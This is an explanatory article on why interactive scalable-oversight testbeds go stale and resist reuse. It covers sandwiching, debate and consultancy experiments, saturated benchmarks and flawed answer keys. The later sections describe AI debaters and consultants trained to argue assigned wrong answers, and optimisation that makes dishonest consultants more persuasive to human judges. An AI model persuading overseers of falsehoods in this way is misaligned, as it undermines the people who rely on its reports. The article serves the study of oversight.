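# Why interactive oversight testbeds go stale and resist reuse

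## What an interactive oversight testbed is

An interactive oversight testbed is a live experiment in which people, with help from AI models, try to judge work that they could not reliably judge alone. Researchers use it to study scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on such work. Typically, a person gets a hard question, asks a model about it in a chat window for as long as the rules allow, and gives an answer, which the researchers compare with an answer key. AI models keep improving, so a testbed that was informative one year may be much less so the next. A second research group that wants to reuse a testbed will also find much of what goes into it, from the model to the people, hard to obtain.

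### Why oversight is hard to test

Developers train AI assistants partly on human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs. The developer then trains a second model to predict those judgments and uses its predictions to train the first. This depends on how well people can judge the outputs. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that raters who cannot tell true outputs from false ones will train a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) calls for a better method, one that supplies reliable labels, reward signals or critiques and continues to do so after models reach broadly human-level performance.

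To find out whether such a method works, a team has to compare its verdicts with the truth. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes why this is difficult. Researchers want oversight methods for questions that have no other source of truth, since if they had one, they would simply train on it. But without one, they cannot measure whether the method gave the right answer. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) identifies this lack of trusted ground truth as a distinct way for an evaluation to fail. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that when researchers split a hard research task into pieces, some pieces are likely to remain judgment calls on which human experts disagree, and it is unclear who could supply the correct answers for those.

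Irving and Askell's solution was to start with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not. In one of their suggested setups, two experts in a field argue opposite sides of a settled question before a lay judge. The experimenters must know the true answer, the judge must find the false one plausible, the experts must know more than the judge, and the judge must still be able to check a few facts. Irving and Askell recognized that these conditions are in tension, because a question can easily be too hard for the experimenters or too easy for the judge.

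They also tried the idea informally on a question from theoretical computer science, and the layperson judging it sided with the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert never found out because the format left little room for interaction. In a second attempt, they let the judge ask questions throughout. This is only an anecdote, but it shows why so much of this work uses live exchanges, because a judge who only reads a finished transcript cannot reveal a misunderstanding.

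### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, turned the same idea into a research programme in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Cotra started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3 had learned from a vast amount of text about illness and could plausibly give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it continued a prompt as a random internet user might. The problem was how people who know less medicine than the model could get its best advice, and how they would know that they had.

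Cotra proposed to "sandwich" a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at some task and one more capable, and then find a way for the less capable group to reproduce the more capable group's judgments. In one of her examples, expert programmers first fine-tune a coding model, training it further on their own demonstrations and feedback, until it solves small puzzles. People who cannot code then try to bring a model to the same level by some other process. In another, people who speak only English or only French, perhaps with a dictionary, try to match bilingual translators. She wanted tasks without an automatic score. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo Zero, plays better than any human, but it can learn from wins and losses alone, so an overseer has little to do. In the discussion under the essay, Cotra also endorsed a reader's condition that the experts and any data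 from them stay out of the training process entirely.

Bowman and colleagues define three roles in the design. The non-expert participants understand the task and make an honest effort, but lack some skill or knowledge that it requires. The model has most of that skill or knowledge but does not reliably apply it. The experts have all the skill and knowledge the task requires, and take part only at the end, as evaluators. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) still uses these roles, with non-experts who want a model to specify a website for them. In most of its runs, however, a second model simulates the non-expert and a third does the scoring.

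A full research agenda on this plan has two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts try to get the model to do the task reliably, revising their approach until they are convinced they have succeeded. The experts then compare the result with what a model achieves under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers change the oversight technique and run the inner loop again. The aim is a technique that makes the inner loop succeed on the first attempt without expert correction, because no expert would be able to correct a system that outperforms all of them.

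That last step is an extrapolation, and sandwiching cannot test it directly, since the design needs people who are better than the model. Cotra argues that if a method has let weaker judges match stronger ones in several domains and at several levels of ability, it has a good chance of continuing to work when the model becomes slightly better than the best humans. This seems reasonable when the model is only slightly better, but much less secure when it is far better. One reader of the essay doubted that even the ordinary sandwich problem is tractable. Business owners who know what they want but not the law, and lawyers who know the law but not what their clients want, have faced something like it for centuries, and in this reader's view nobody has a good solution.

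### Debate and consultancy

Sandwiching specifies who takes part but not how they interact. An oversight protocol sets the rules by which a judge and one or more AI models interact before the judge decides. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes debate as the predominant protocol in this research. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a zero-sum game in which two models each state an answer to a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In their example, one model recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument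 that two strong opponents chose to contest, rather than every consideration about the two places. Irving and colleagues showed that, with an idealised judge who can make only quick checks, perfect play would settle any question in the complexity class PSPACE, whereas a judge who inspects single answers reaches only NP, a class that computer scientists believe to be much smaller. They offered this as an analogy. With real people, debate depends on their central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they acknowledged that whether this holds is an empirical question for each setting.

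Debate is usually compared with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced to find out what the opponent in a debate contributes. In consultancy, the judge questions a single expert, the consultant, who argues for one of two answers. The researchers assign the answer at random, so the consultant defends the wrong one half the time. The consultant also gets twice the space per turn, which keeps the amount of argument per round equal to that in a debate. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a lone human faces an expert who may be misleading them. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, note that a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge, and they summarise experiments with human and AI judges as finding lower accuracy under consultancy than under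 debate. But the analogy depends on random assignment, and an ordinary assistant is not assigned the wrong side and may well be right more than half the time. Some later work uses the term more loosely. *Confirmation bias* (2025), for example, applies "interactive open consultancy" to unstructured conversation with a model.

### A worked example from 2022

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tested plain conversation. Cotra's proposal was still untried when they published their experiment in November 2022, and they wanted mainly to show that running such an experiment was possible.

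The researchers chose two existing sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU consists largely of questions from practice tests for school, university and professional exams, many of which call for specialist knowledge that the participants lacked. QuALITY asks about short stories of around 5,000 words. A careful reader would need 15 to 30 minutes per story, so the researchers kept participants short of time by allowing five minutes per question, and gave the model the full text.

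Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited five people for each task. The researchers removed one unusually able person from each group, so the results cover the other four. Participants worked on a web page with a chat pane beside the question, its four options and a five-step confidence scale. They could ask the model anything, but the page did not send it the question automatically, so they had to decide how to present it. A reset button cleared the conversation from the model's context but left it visible to the participant, which was useful because the model tended to stay consistent with its earlier mistakes. After each answer, the page showed the correct one. Everyone answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it, so any learning effect would make the model look less useful.

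The model was an Anthropic dialogue assistant with 52 billion parameters. For a fair comparison, the researchers also tried to get the model's best performance without a human. Their strongest method had the model write out its reasoning twenty times for each question and used a second model to pick the most promising attempt. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Condition | MMLU | QuALITY with time limit |
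|---|---|---|
| People without the model | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Published expert estimate | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model beat the model's best solo result by about ten points on both tasks. A hundred questions is a small sample, and chance alone would move one person's score by roughly four points either way. But every participant included in the results scored above 71 percent with the model's help, so the gain does not come from one or two of them. Pooling the four participants' answers in a confidence-weighted vote raised accuracy to 78.0 percent on MMLU and 86.0 percent on QuALITY.

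The headroom for an oversight protocol to show a benefit is the difference between the model's own accuracy and the expert reference. It was 24.4 points on MMLU and 26.6 on QuALITY, and individual participants recovered about two fifths of it. The expert reference for QuALITY comes from human readers without a time limit. The MMLU reference is less reliable because it is a guess by the benchmark's creators at what a committee of experts would score, and Bowman and colleagues knew of no other human scores on those questions. If real experts would score 85 percent, the headroom on MMLU shrinks by a fifth.

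The participants' notes suggest where the gain came from. On MMLU, they learned to trust the model on facts and to distrust it on arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Several asked it about each answer option in a separate true-or-false question, with a reset in between, and looked for inconsistencies. On QuALITY, they asked the model for quotations and searched the story to check that the quotations were real. Their average confidence on MMLU also rose, from 54 percent without the model to 80 percent with it. But when the pooled vote reached the maximum confidence of 99 percent, the answer was right only 81 percent of the time on MMLU and 88 percent on QuALITY.

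Bowman and colleagues relaxed Cotra's design in two ways. They kept the model fixed, so participants could talk to it but could not inspect or retrain it. They also used the datasets' existing labels in place of experts, so no experts were needed during the experiment. Both choices made the experiment far cheaper, but they also limited it to unambiguous multiple-choice questions. That format is common on the web, so the model had to some extent already trained on it, whereas oversight will matter most on tasks unlike those in training.

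They listed further reasons for caution. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which removed a central difficulty of oversight, knowing when a method is reliable enough to use. Even so, their accuracy hardly improved between the first and second halves of the assisted work. Conversation reveals only what a model says when asked, and the model may contain more information. Excluding the two strongest participants introduced a selection effect. People also sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible, which rules the method out for high-stakes use. The experiment is best read as showing that sandwiching was feasible with one 2022 model, and its ten-point gain as a result specific to that model, those questions and eight people.

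### The parts of a testbed

The same experiment serves to name the parts from which researchers assemble any testbed of this kind.

| Part | What it is | The version of Bowman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task set with answer key | Questions, and reference answers for scoring | 100 questions per condition from MMLU or QuALITY, with the datasets' own labels |
| AI model | The system that helps the judge or argues before the judge | A 52-billion-parameter Anthropic assistant |
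| Interface | The software through which judge and model meet | A custom web page with chat, reset button, confidence scale and, for QuALITY, a timer |
| Oversight protocol | The rules of the exchange | Free conversation, after which the person decides |
| Participants | The people who take part | Two groups of five paid workers, four of each in the results |
| Comparison conditions | Runs and reference figures that give the main result a meaning | People alone, the model alone, published expert estimates |

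A testbed's interface and protocol are easy to confuse but need separate descriptions. Adding a reset button or a search box can change what a judge learns in a debate, even though the rules stay the same.

Comparison conditions deserve more attention than they usually get, because a score of 75.4 percent means little by itself. It becomes informative when compared with the deference baseline, which is the score a participant would get by accepting the model's answer every time. The model-alone condition approximates this baseline. A good comparison also changes only one thing. In the fact-checking experiments of *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), all participants had the same screen, except that assisted participants also saw a blue box with the AI assistant's information.

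The table leaves out the capability gap, the difference in ability on a given task between the judge and the AI model, although the testbed depends on it. The gap arises from the questions, the model and the participants together, and sometimes from a rule such as the five-minute limit. A new model therefore changes the gap even if the questions and participants stay the same.

### Going stale and resisting reuse

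A testbed is stale when it no longer measures what it was built to measure, not simply when it is old. If the 2022 experiment were rerun with only the model changed, to one that scores 90 percent on MMLU unaided, participants could still chat with the model, choose answers and receive a percentage score. But a participant who copied every answer from the model would match the expert estimate, and one who thought independently would probably do worse. The score would then measure how readily people defer to the model, so it would be a mistake to treat it as evidence about oversight.

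A testbed resists reuse when another group cannot run it or build on it, even if it is still valid. The 2022 experiment had this problem from the start. Anyone could download the two question sets, but Anthropic had not otherwise published the model, and a team member had built the web interface for the project. An outside group could have run something similar with another model, but it could not have told whether a different result came from the new model, interface or participants.

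A testbed can also resist reuse without going stale. In the main experiments of Michael and colleagues, the debaters were human, so improvements in AI models can't make the experiments outdated. The team released its code and a dataset, but another group would still have to find debaters. Twelve of the 19 participants were undergraduates from New York University's debate team, and collecting the debates took from February to August 2023.

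The distinction matters because the remedies can conflict. A group that switches to the newest model every few months keeps its testbed close to the systems people want to oversee, but can no longer compare its new results with its earlier ones. If it instead freezes a model that everyone can download, others can repeat the experiment for years, but the model becomes increasingly outdated.

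## Task sets and the closing capability gap

Of all the parts of a testbed, the questions change least. A group that downloads MMLU today gets much the same text as Bowman and colleagues did in 2022. What changes is how well the available models answer it, and a sandwiching experiment works only while the model stays between the non-expert and the expert. If J, M and E are the shares of questions that the unaided judge, the model and the expert get right, the condition is

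J < M < E

The difference M − J is the capability gap, and E − M is the headroom. They add up to E − J, which depends only on the questions and the people. A better model therefore widens the capability gap and shrinks the headroom by the same amount.

### How well the condition held in 2022

MMLU, one of the two tasks Bowman and colleagues used, satisfies the constraints of sandwiching less well than they claimed. When asked each question plainly, the model got 57.2 percent right, the same as the average for unaided participants. It reached 65.6 percent only with a more elaborate method, which on MMLU began by showing it five other questions with their correct answers. The strict design forbids even this small amount of expert help. The four lay participants could also match the model's best score without any AI. A confidence-weighted vote of their unaided answers scored 66.0 percent, and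 a 0.4-point difference is negligible on a sample of 100 questions.

| Task and prompting method | Unaided person (J) | Model (M) | Expert estimate (E) | Capability gap | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, plain question | 57.2 | 57.2 | 90.0 | 0.0 | 32.8 |
| MMLU, best method | 57.2 | 65.6 | 90.0 | 8.4 | 24.4 |
| QuALITY, plain question | 48.6 | 59.2 | 93.5 | 10.6 | 34.3 |
| QuALITY, best method | 48.6 | 66.9 | 93.5 | 18.3 | 26.6 |

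QuALITY met the condition by a wider margin because the time limit limited how well people could do. Even the pooled vote of unaided participants was only 50.0 percent accurate.

Whether MMLU counted as a sandwiching task in 2022 depended on how the researchers prompted the model and on whether they included one of the five participants. The person they excluded from the MMLU group scored 84 percent without help, and the one they excluded from the QuALITY group scored 89 percent, both higher than the model's best score on the same task. Had these two stayed in, the unaided averages would have been about 62.6 percent on MMLU and 56.7 percent on QuALITY, and the average person would have beaten the model's MMLU score with a plain prompt.

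Two partners with equal scores can still help each other if they get different questions wrong, and the gain of about ten points on MMLU may partly reflect this. The participants' notes are consistent with it, since people relied on the model for facts and distrusted its arithmetic. The gain shows a real benefit of working together, but it is weaker evidence about supervising a model that is clearly more capable than its supervisor.

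### Fewer mistakes left to catch

On MMLU, participants recovered 9.8 of the 24.4 points of headroom, or about two fifths. The share recovered is (T − M) / (E − M), where T is the score of the person and model together, M is the model's score alone, and E is the estimated expert score. This measure puts models of different strength on one scale, but it becomes unstable as M approaches E. With a model at 88 percent and the same expert estimate, the headroom would be two points, while chance alone would move one person's score on 100 questions by about three. If the expert estimate were two points too high, there would be no headroom.

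At 65.6 percent accuracy, a model makes about 34 errors per 100 questions for an overseer to catch. At 96 percent, it makes four. To give the overseer as many errors as before, the researchers would need about 860 questions, and they would have to pay people to answer all of them.

Participants in the 2022 experiment had up to five minutes for each QuALITY question. If they used all of it, 100 questions would take one person a little over eight hours, and 860 would take about 72. At the minimum of 20 dollars an hour that Surge AI paid, the wage for one participant in one condition would rise from about 170 to about 1,430 dollars. A large laboratory could afford that, but questions that are still hard for a good model usually take people much longer than five minutes. At half an hour each, 860 questions would take 430 hours, or nearly eleven working weeks per person. The participant would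 spend most of that time confirming right answers and seems unlikely to stay equally alert for the 34 wrong ones.

### GPQA, a set written with oversight in mind

David Rein and colleagues, including Bowman and Michael, released GPQA in November 2023. LabIndex, a directory of AI benchmarks, lists GPQA's purpose as enabling scalable oversight experiments. Specialists wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry so that a web search would not reveal the answers. According to the leaderboard site Steel.dev, experts with a PhD in the relevant field got 65 percent right, or 74 percent after discounting mistakes identified afterwards. Skilled non-experts, with more than half an hour of unrestricted web access per question, got 34 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

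This was close to ideal for sandwiching. Any model that scored between 34 and 65 percent would satisfy the condition, and researchers did not need an artificial time limit to hold the non-experts back.

Models have since surpassed that range. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported that the company's new flagship model scored 96.0 percent on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions selected for difficulty and quality. In the same table, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 95.3 percent, and the lowest of the six models scored 92.6 percent. Those figures come from a developer, but Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, compared developers' GPQA scores with its own for models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that most agreed closely. On the *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard from Vals AI, an independent evaluator, the best score on 1 September 2026 was 95.45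 percent, equivalent to 189 of the 198 questions and one fewer than OpenAI's figure. Vals AI has archived the benchmark as saturated and no longer runs it on new models.

It is less clear how far the models have passed the experts, because the summaries disagree about the expert score on the Diamond subset. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page gives 65 percent, which is Steel.dev's figure for GPQA as a whole. Another page of LabIndex gives 81.3 percent for Diamond alone. Even with the higher figure, the model's score of 96.0 percent is 14.7 points above the expert score, so the headroom is negative and an individual expert can no longer serve as the upper reference. The only reference still above the model is the answer key, which was written by specialists of the same kind.

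Some of the answer key is also disputed. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had specialists review all 198 Diamond questions and set aside seven as unreliable because the new specialists disagreed with the original question writers. For several of these, one of GPQA's validators had already expressed doubt. A model that scores 96 percent misses about eight questions. If those included all seven disputed ones, an overseer would have only one undisputed mistake to find. The overlap is probably smaller, but even eight mistakes are very few for an experiment. LabIndex also cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8 percent of the questions, or around 16, may be invalid, which is twice as many as the model misses.

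A team can still use GPQA for sandwiching by choosing an older or smaller model that falls within the range. The experiment is then valid, but it tests oversight of a model weaker than the best current systems.

### Harder questions and the trouble with their keys

Writing harder questions restores the headroom for a while, but it makes the expert reference more expensive and the answer key less reliable.

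FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of original mathematics problems, would be expensive to use for sandwiching. According to the *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take several days. The problems also cover most major branches, so no one person could provide a human score for the whole set, and a sandwiching team would have to hire a different specialist for each small group of questions. Even the hardest problems did not stay beyond the reach of models for long. Tier 4, the most difficult part, has 43 problems, two of them public. OpenAI reports a score of 97.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems.

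The same problems show how often an answer key can be wrong. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In the corrected version, released on 12 June, Epoch AI had revised 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the original 350. In Tier 4, these changes affected 19 of 50 problems. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted every one of them. The review relied on AI, although Epoch AI planned a thorough human review before releasing the corrected scores. An oversight experiment needs a reference that is independent of the models under study, but on questions this hard, the people who maintain the reference already need help from models to find its mistakes.

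Errors in an answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions, and no model ever gives the wrong answer printed in the key. A model that solves 70 percent of the other 950 questions makes 285 real mistakes on them but is scored as making 335, so the key causes about one in seven of its counted mistakes. A model that solves 98 percent of them makes 19 real mistakes but is scored as making 69, so the same key causes 72 percent of its counted mistakes. If someone then publishes the questions that the second model "failed" as a harder set, nearly three quarters of the answers in the new set's key will be wrong.

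According to OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks with automatic tests, the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, which leaves about 144 failures. An automated pipeline flagged 200 of the tasks as broken, and human engineers identified 249. Both counts are higher than the best model's number of failures. The model must therefore have passed at least 56 of the 200 flagged tasks, so some of its successes are doubtful too.

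There is also evidence for the danger of choosing questions because models fail them. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 PhD-level questions, designed so that the leading models of the time would fail. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the research organisation FutureHouse audited the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions, using its own AI literature-search agent and independent specialists. Published research directly contradicted about 30 percent of the official answers and supported about half, while the rest depended on interpretation. Ríos traces the errors to the rule for selecting questions. That explanation fits the arithmetic above, though the question writers may simply have been careless.

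Recchia and colleagues met the same difficulty on medical exam questions. They took 319 questions from an existing set, MedQA, including 255 chosen because a version of GPT-4 had answered them wrongly according to the key. Two practising clinicians then answered each question without seeing the key. They could search the web, and they reported a median of 29 minutes per question. At that pace, answering every question twice would take roughly 300 hours of clinicians' time. On 97 of the 319 questions, neither clinician gave the answer in the key. The researchers could not tell whether the key was wrong, the question was hard, or clinicians trained in British practice disagreed with an American exam, and they excluded all 97 from their results.

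The instructions may also have affected expert opinion. For the last 170 questions, the researchers told the clinicians that the model did badly on this set. After the warning, the agreement of one clinician, who answered all 319 questions, rose from 45.6 to 57.6 percent with the key and fell from 69.1 to 57.6 percent with the model. The other clinicians' answers showed no such change, and the warning was not randomly assigned, so the shift could have another cause. Still, the warning may have influenced which questions counted as reliable.

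Faulty answer keys can reverse the result of an oversight experiment, whereas on a leaderboard they are less harmful because they lower every good model's score by a similar amount. When the key is wrong, a participant who verifies and accepts a correct model answer loses a point, while one who reasons his way to the key's wrong answer gains one. If real model errors are rare, a few such cases can decide whether a protocol seems to help.

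### Solutions with marked errors

In FindTheFlaws, the judge gets a question with a long worked solution, rather than a question with one right answer, and has to decide whether the solution is sound and, if not, say what is wrong with it. Experts have already recorded where the error is, what it consists of, or both. The collection has five parts: medicine, university-level mathematics and science, the GPQA Diamond questions, Python programming, and a mixed set called CELS with material from law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban.

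The 191 GPQA questions that survived the check each have a correct solution and a deceptive one. GPT-4 wrote the first drafts. The researchers then asked 20 specialists, 17 of whom had a PhD in a relevant field, to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert who could search the web and use a calculator. The specialists changed 165 of the 198 deceptive drafts and accepted the rest. Each solution has numbered steps, and the key gives the number of the first false step.

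This format removes the shortage of errors. In an ordinary testbed, the mistakes come from the model's own answers, so they disappear as the model improves. Here they are built into the task set, where half of the solutions are flawed. A sample of 100 solutions will therefore contain about 50 errors whichever model assists the overseer, and researchers don't have to buy 860 judgments to collect 34 mistakes.

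Asking judges for the specific error also makes it harder for them to score well without finding it. A judge who rejects everything will catch every flaw, and the March 2025 results include a mild case of this. The figures are percentages on the GPQA part of the collection.

| Model | Flawed solutions rejected | Correct solutions accepted | First error identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 68.1 | 54.2 | 31.4 |
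| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 74.9 | 65.9 | 41.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8 | 37.7 | 53.4 |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 95.8 | 55.5 | 61.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 92.1 | 58.1 | 65.4 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected nearly all the flawed solutions, but it also rejected most of the correct ones, and it identified the error only about half the time. GPT-4o scored close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet on verdicts overall but 24 points lower on identifying errors. Scoring only the verdicts would have missed these failures to identify errors. Verdicts were also insufficient in the programming part, where reviewers found problems in 323 of 648 arguments that had reached the right conclusion about a piece of code.

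The labels on such items should last, because a false step in a proof stays false, but the experiment can still go stale as the assistant helping the judge improves. If the assistant spots flaws better than any expert, the headroom is gone again, and the judge does best to accept whatever the assistant reports. By March 2025 this had happened on much of the collection. On the medical questions, o3-mini gave the right verdict on 84.2 percent of the solutions and a single clinician on 57.7 percent, although a panel of clinicians might have done better. Recchia and colleagues concluded that Lojban was the only part on which every model they tested fell significantly below human experts.

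Recchia and colleagues had no human scores for the GPQA part or for the 95 mathematics and science problems. As a substitute, they gave an AI model the correct and the flawed solution side by side and checked whether it located the same first error as the experts. It did so for 73.8 percent of the GPQA solutions and 92.6 percent of the others. The best unaided models reached 65.4 and 74.7 percent, so some gap remained in 2025. The GPQA result also suggests a limit of the format, since the model and the experts placed the first error differently in about a quarter of cases even with the correct solution in view. Recchia and colleagues take this as a sign that the location of an error is often ambiguous.

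Models have improved a great deal since those tests. A model that can solve nearly all the GPQA questions can work out its own solution and look for the step where the given one differs, so that part probably has less headroom now.

Recchia and colleagues argue that even saturated parts stay useful, because researchers can still test whether a protocol helps a weak judge oversee a middling model. They add that protocols that work on unsaturated questions are more likely to carry over to future systems. The stored errors are also becoming dated. They come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models and from specialists imitating a deceiver, and the researchers warn that a model that was actually trying to deceive might make different kinds of errors. They also used a Claude model to decide whether a description of an error matched the expert's, so a group that replaces this grader with a newer one may get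 different scores from the same answers.

Lojban, the part where models had the clearest room left to improve in 2025, is also the hardest to find reviewers for. The main reviewer had chaired the committee that defines the language, and few people could replace them. The second reviewer objected to 18 of the 48 questions, saying that neither of the two sentences to choose from was grammatical. The main reviewer replied that the Lojban community disagrees about the relevant rule, and the researchers marked the 18 questions so that others could leave them out.

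## Gaps created by hidden texts, time limits and assigned answers

The leading models are already too strong for sandwiching on many question sets, but researchers can create the gap themselves by withholding something from the judge or controlling how often the model gives wrong advice. The experiment then depends much less on finding a model of the right strength. Many debate experiments work this way, and the best known used QuALITY, the set of questions about short stories that Bowman and colleagues used in their 2022 experiment.

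### Four devices

| Device | What it holds fixed | What still changes with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the source text | What a human judge knows at the start | How well the model selects and presents evidence, and whether an AI judge remembers the text |
| Limiting the judge's time | Roughly how much the judge can read | The model's own accuracy, and so the headroom |
| Assigning answers | The share of wrong advice, usually half | How willingly and how convincingly the model defends a wrong answer |
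| Choosing questions by the model's errors | The share of wrong advice, at any rate the researchers want | Which questions qualify, and what kinds of mistakes are left |

Hiding the text creates an information gap. The debaters read a story, while the judge sees only the question, two possible answers, and the debaters' arguments and short quotations. Software checks each quotation against the story, so the judge knows which ones are genuine. The stories are old, obscure science fiction, and human judges start with almost no idea of the answer. In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, the judge initially gave each answer a 45 to 55 percent chance of being correct in 91 percent of cases. The gap remains as AI improves, provided the judge can't look up the story.

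The gap is less secure when the judge is an AI model. Michael and colleagues warn that the stories, which are free online, were probably in GPT-4's training data, so an AI judge might remember the plot. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, checked for this by giving AI judges the questions without the transcript. The judges got 48 percent right, about what guessing would produce. This rules out the problem for the models of 2023, but a group with a newer judge would have to repeat the check.

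Under a time limit, the judge can see the text but can't read all of it. This lowers the judge's unaided score but not the model's, because the model reads the whole story in seconds, so the headroom still shrinks as models improve.

It is also hard to know whether the time limit constrains people's performance. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave online workers 90 seconds with a QuALITY story. The median worker submitted an answer after 54 to 69 seconds, depending on the condition. In pilots, accuracy was nearly the same with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds. The workers earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for a right answer, so the pay may have affected how long they spent as much as the timer did.

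Assigning answers controls the model's advice rather than the judge's knowledge. A consultant's side is chosen at random, so a judge who always accepts its answer will be right half the time, however good the model is. Hidden-text experiments depend on this. In Khan and colleagues' study, an AI judge that could read the story answered 92.5 percent of the questions correctly. Human judges who followed debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, reached 88 percent. A person who asked such a model for its honest answer and accepted it would probably have done at least as well as one who judged a debate. The experiment is informative only because assigning answers rules this out, so it shows what judges can do when they have no reason to trust the model.

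Researchers can also set the error rate by running the model on a large pool of questions, noting which answers are wrong, and assembling a set with the proportion of errors they want. In a 2025 experiment, Recchia and colleagues fixed the error rate at one in four, which puts the deference baseline at 75 percent. With this method, the errors are the model's own mistakes rather than positions someone told it to defend.

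Better models make fewer such mistakes, so the pool of questions has to grow. Only the model has to answer the whole pool, which costs far less than paying people to do it. Questions with a wrong answer key will also collect among the supposed errors. Different models fail on different questions, so a version of the testbed for a new model may keep the same error rate but lose most of the original items. The error rate is exact only for stored answers, because a model in a live chat may correct itself when a participant presses it.

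### Short debates with the story in view

Parrish and colleagues began with the simplest form of debate. They hired 14 experienced writers, who each read a story and argued for a preassigned answer in at most 500 characters, with one to three quotations. Half of the 2,944 arguments defended a wrong answer. The researchers chose wrong answers that had fooled hurried readers or that careful readers had picked as the best distractor. Then 194 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged the questions with the story alone, with the story and the quotations, or with the story, the quotations and the arguments.

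Workers were most accurate when they had the story and the quotations but not the arguments. Parrish and colleagues suggested that the arguments might not have helped because the writers made their cases separately and never responded to each other.

They tested that idea later the same year in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Professional writers added a rebuttal to each argument, with new quotations. The judges were 16 freelancers, the better half of a pilot group of 32, who had five minutes per judgment and could abstain. After the rebuttals, judges who saw the arguments chose the right answer 72.2 percent of the time and the wrong one 20.7 percent. With the quotations alone, the figures were 74.8 and 17.5 percent. When the researchers penalized wrong answers more heavily, judges abstained more often,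 but the arguments still made no difference.

None of these differences in accuracy was statistically significant. With only sixteen judges, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, though accuracy was mostly lower with the arguments. Bad writing does not seem to explain the lack of a clear benefit, since two readers graded a sample of the arguments and gave them an average above seven out of ten.

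### Debates about a hidden story

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge. The 19 participants served as both debaters and judges, in different debates. Debaters wrote up to 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be verified quotations. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. The scoring rule rewarded honest probabilities and subtracted a small penalty for each extra round, because an endless debate would eventually reveal the whole story.

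Judges chose the right answer in 84 percent of 154 human debates and 74 percent of 96 human consultancies. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.04). The researchers added consultancy in June 2023, four months after the debates began, rather than running the two conditions side by side. Human debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies.

The same team ran the experiment with GPT-4 as the debater and found no advantage for debate. Judges were right in 78 percent of the AI debates and 80 percent of the AI consultancies. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much of the story per round as the human debaters, and 35 percent of what it quoted in debates was a repeat.

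Khan and colleagues then did find an advantage with AI debaters. They recruited 30 human judges and kept 21, based on how much they agreed with one another and how well they explained their decisions. In the main test, these judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions. Each debate had three rounds, with a limit of 150 words per argument. In the static version, the judge read a finished transcript, while in the interactive version, the judge could question the debaters after each round.

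They also optimized the debaters for persuasiveness. The debater wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model, which had not seen the story, picked the one most likely to convince a judge. In a tournament with an AI judge, debaters did better when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive ones. The selection never used the correct answers, so it could easily have produced better lying instead. Judge accuracy rose with the debaters' skill, but in consultancy it fell with the consultants' skill, because optimization helped the dishonest consultants more than the honest ones.

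| Experiment | Access to the story | Human judges | Correct with debate (%) | Correct in the comparison condition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Full text, five minutes | 16 | 72.2 | 74.8 (quotations, no arguments) |
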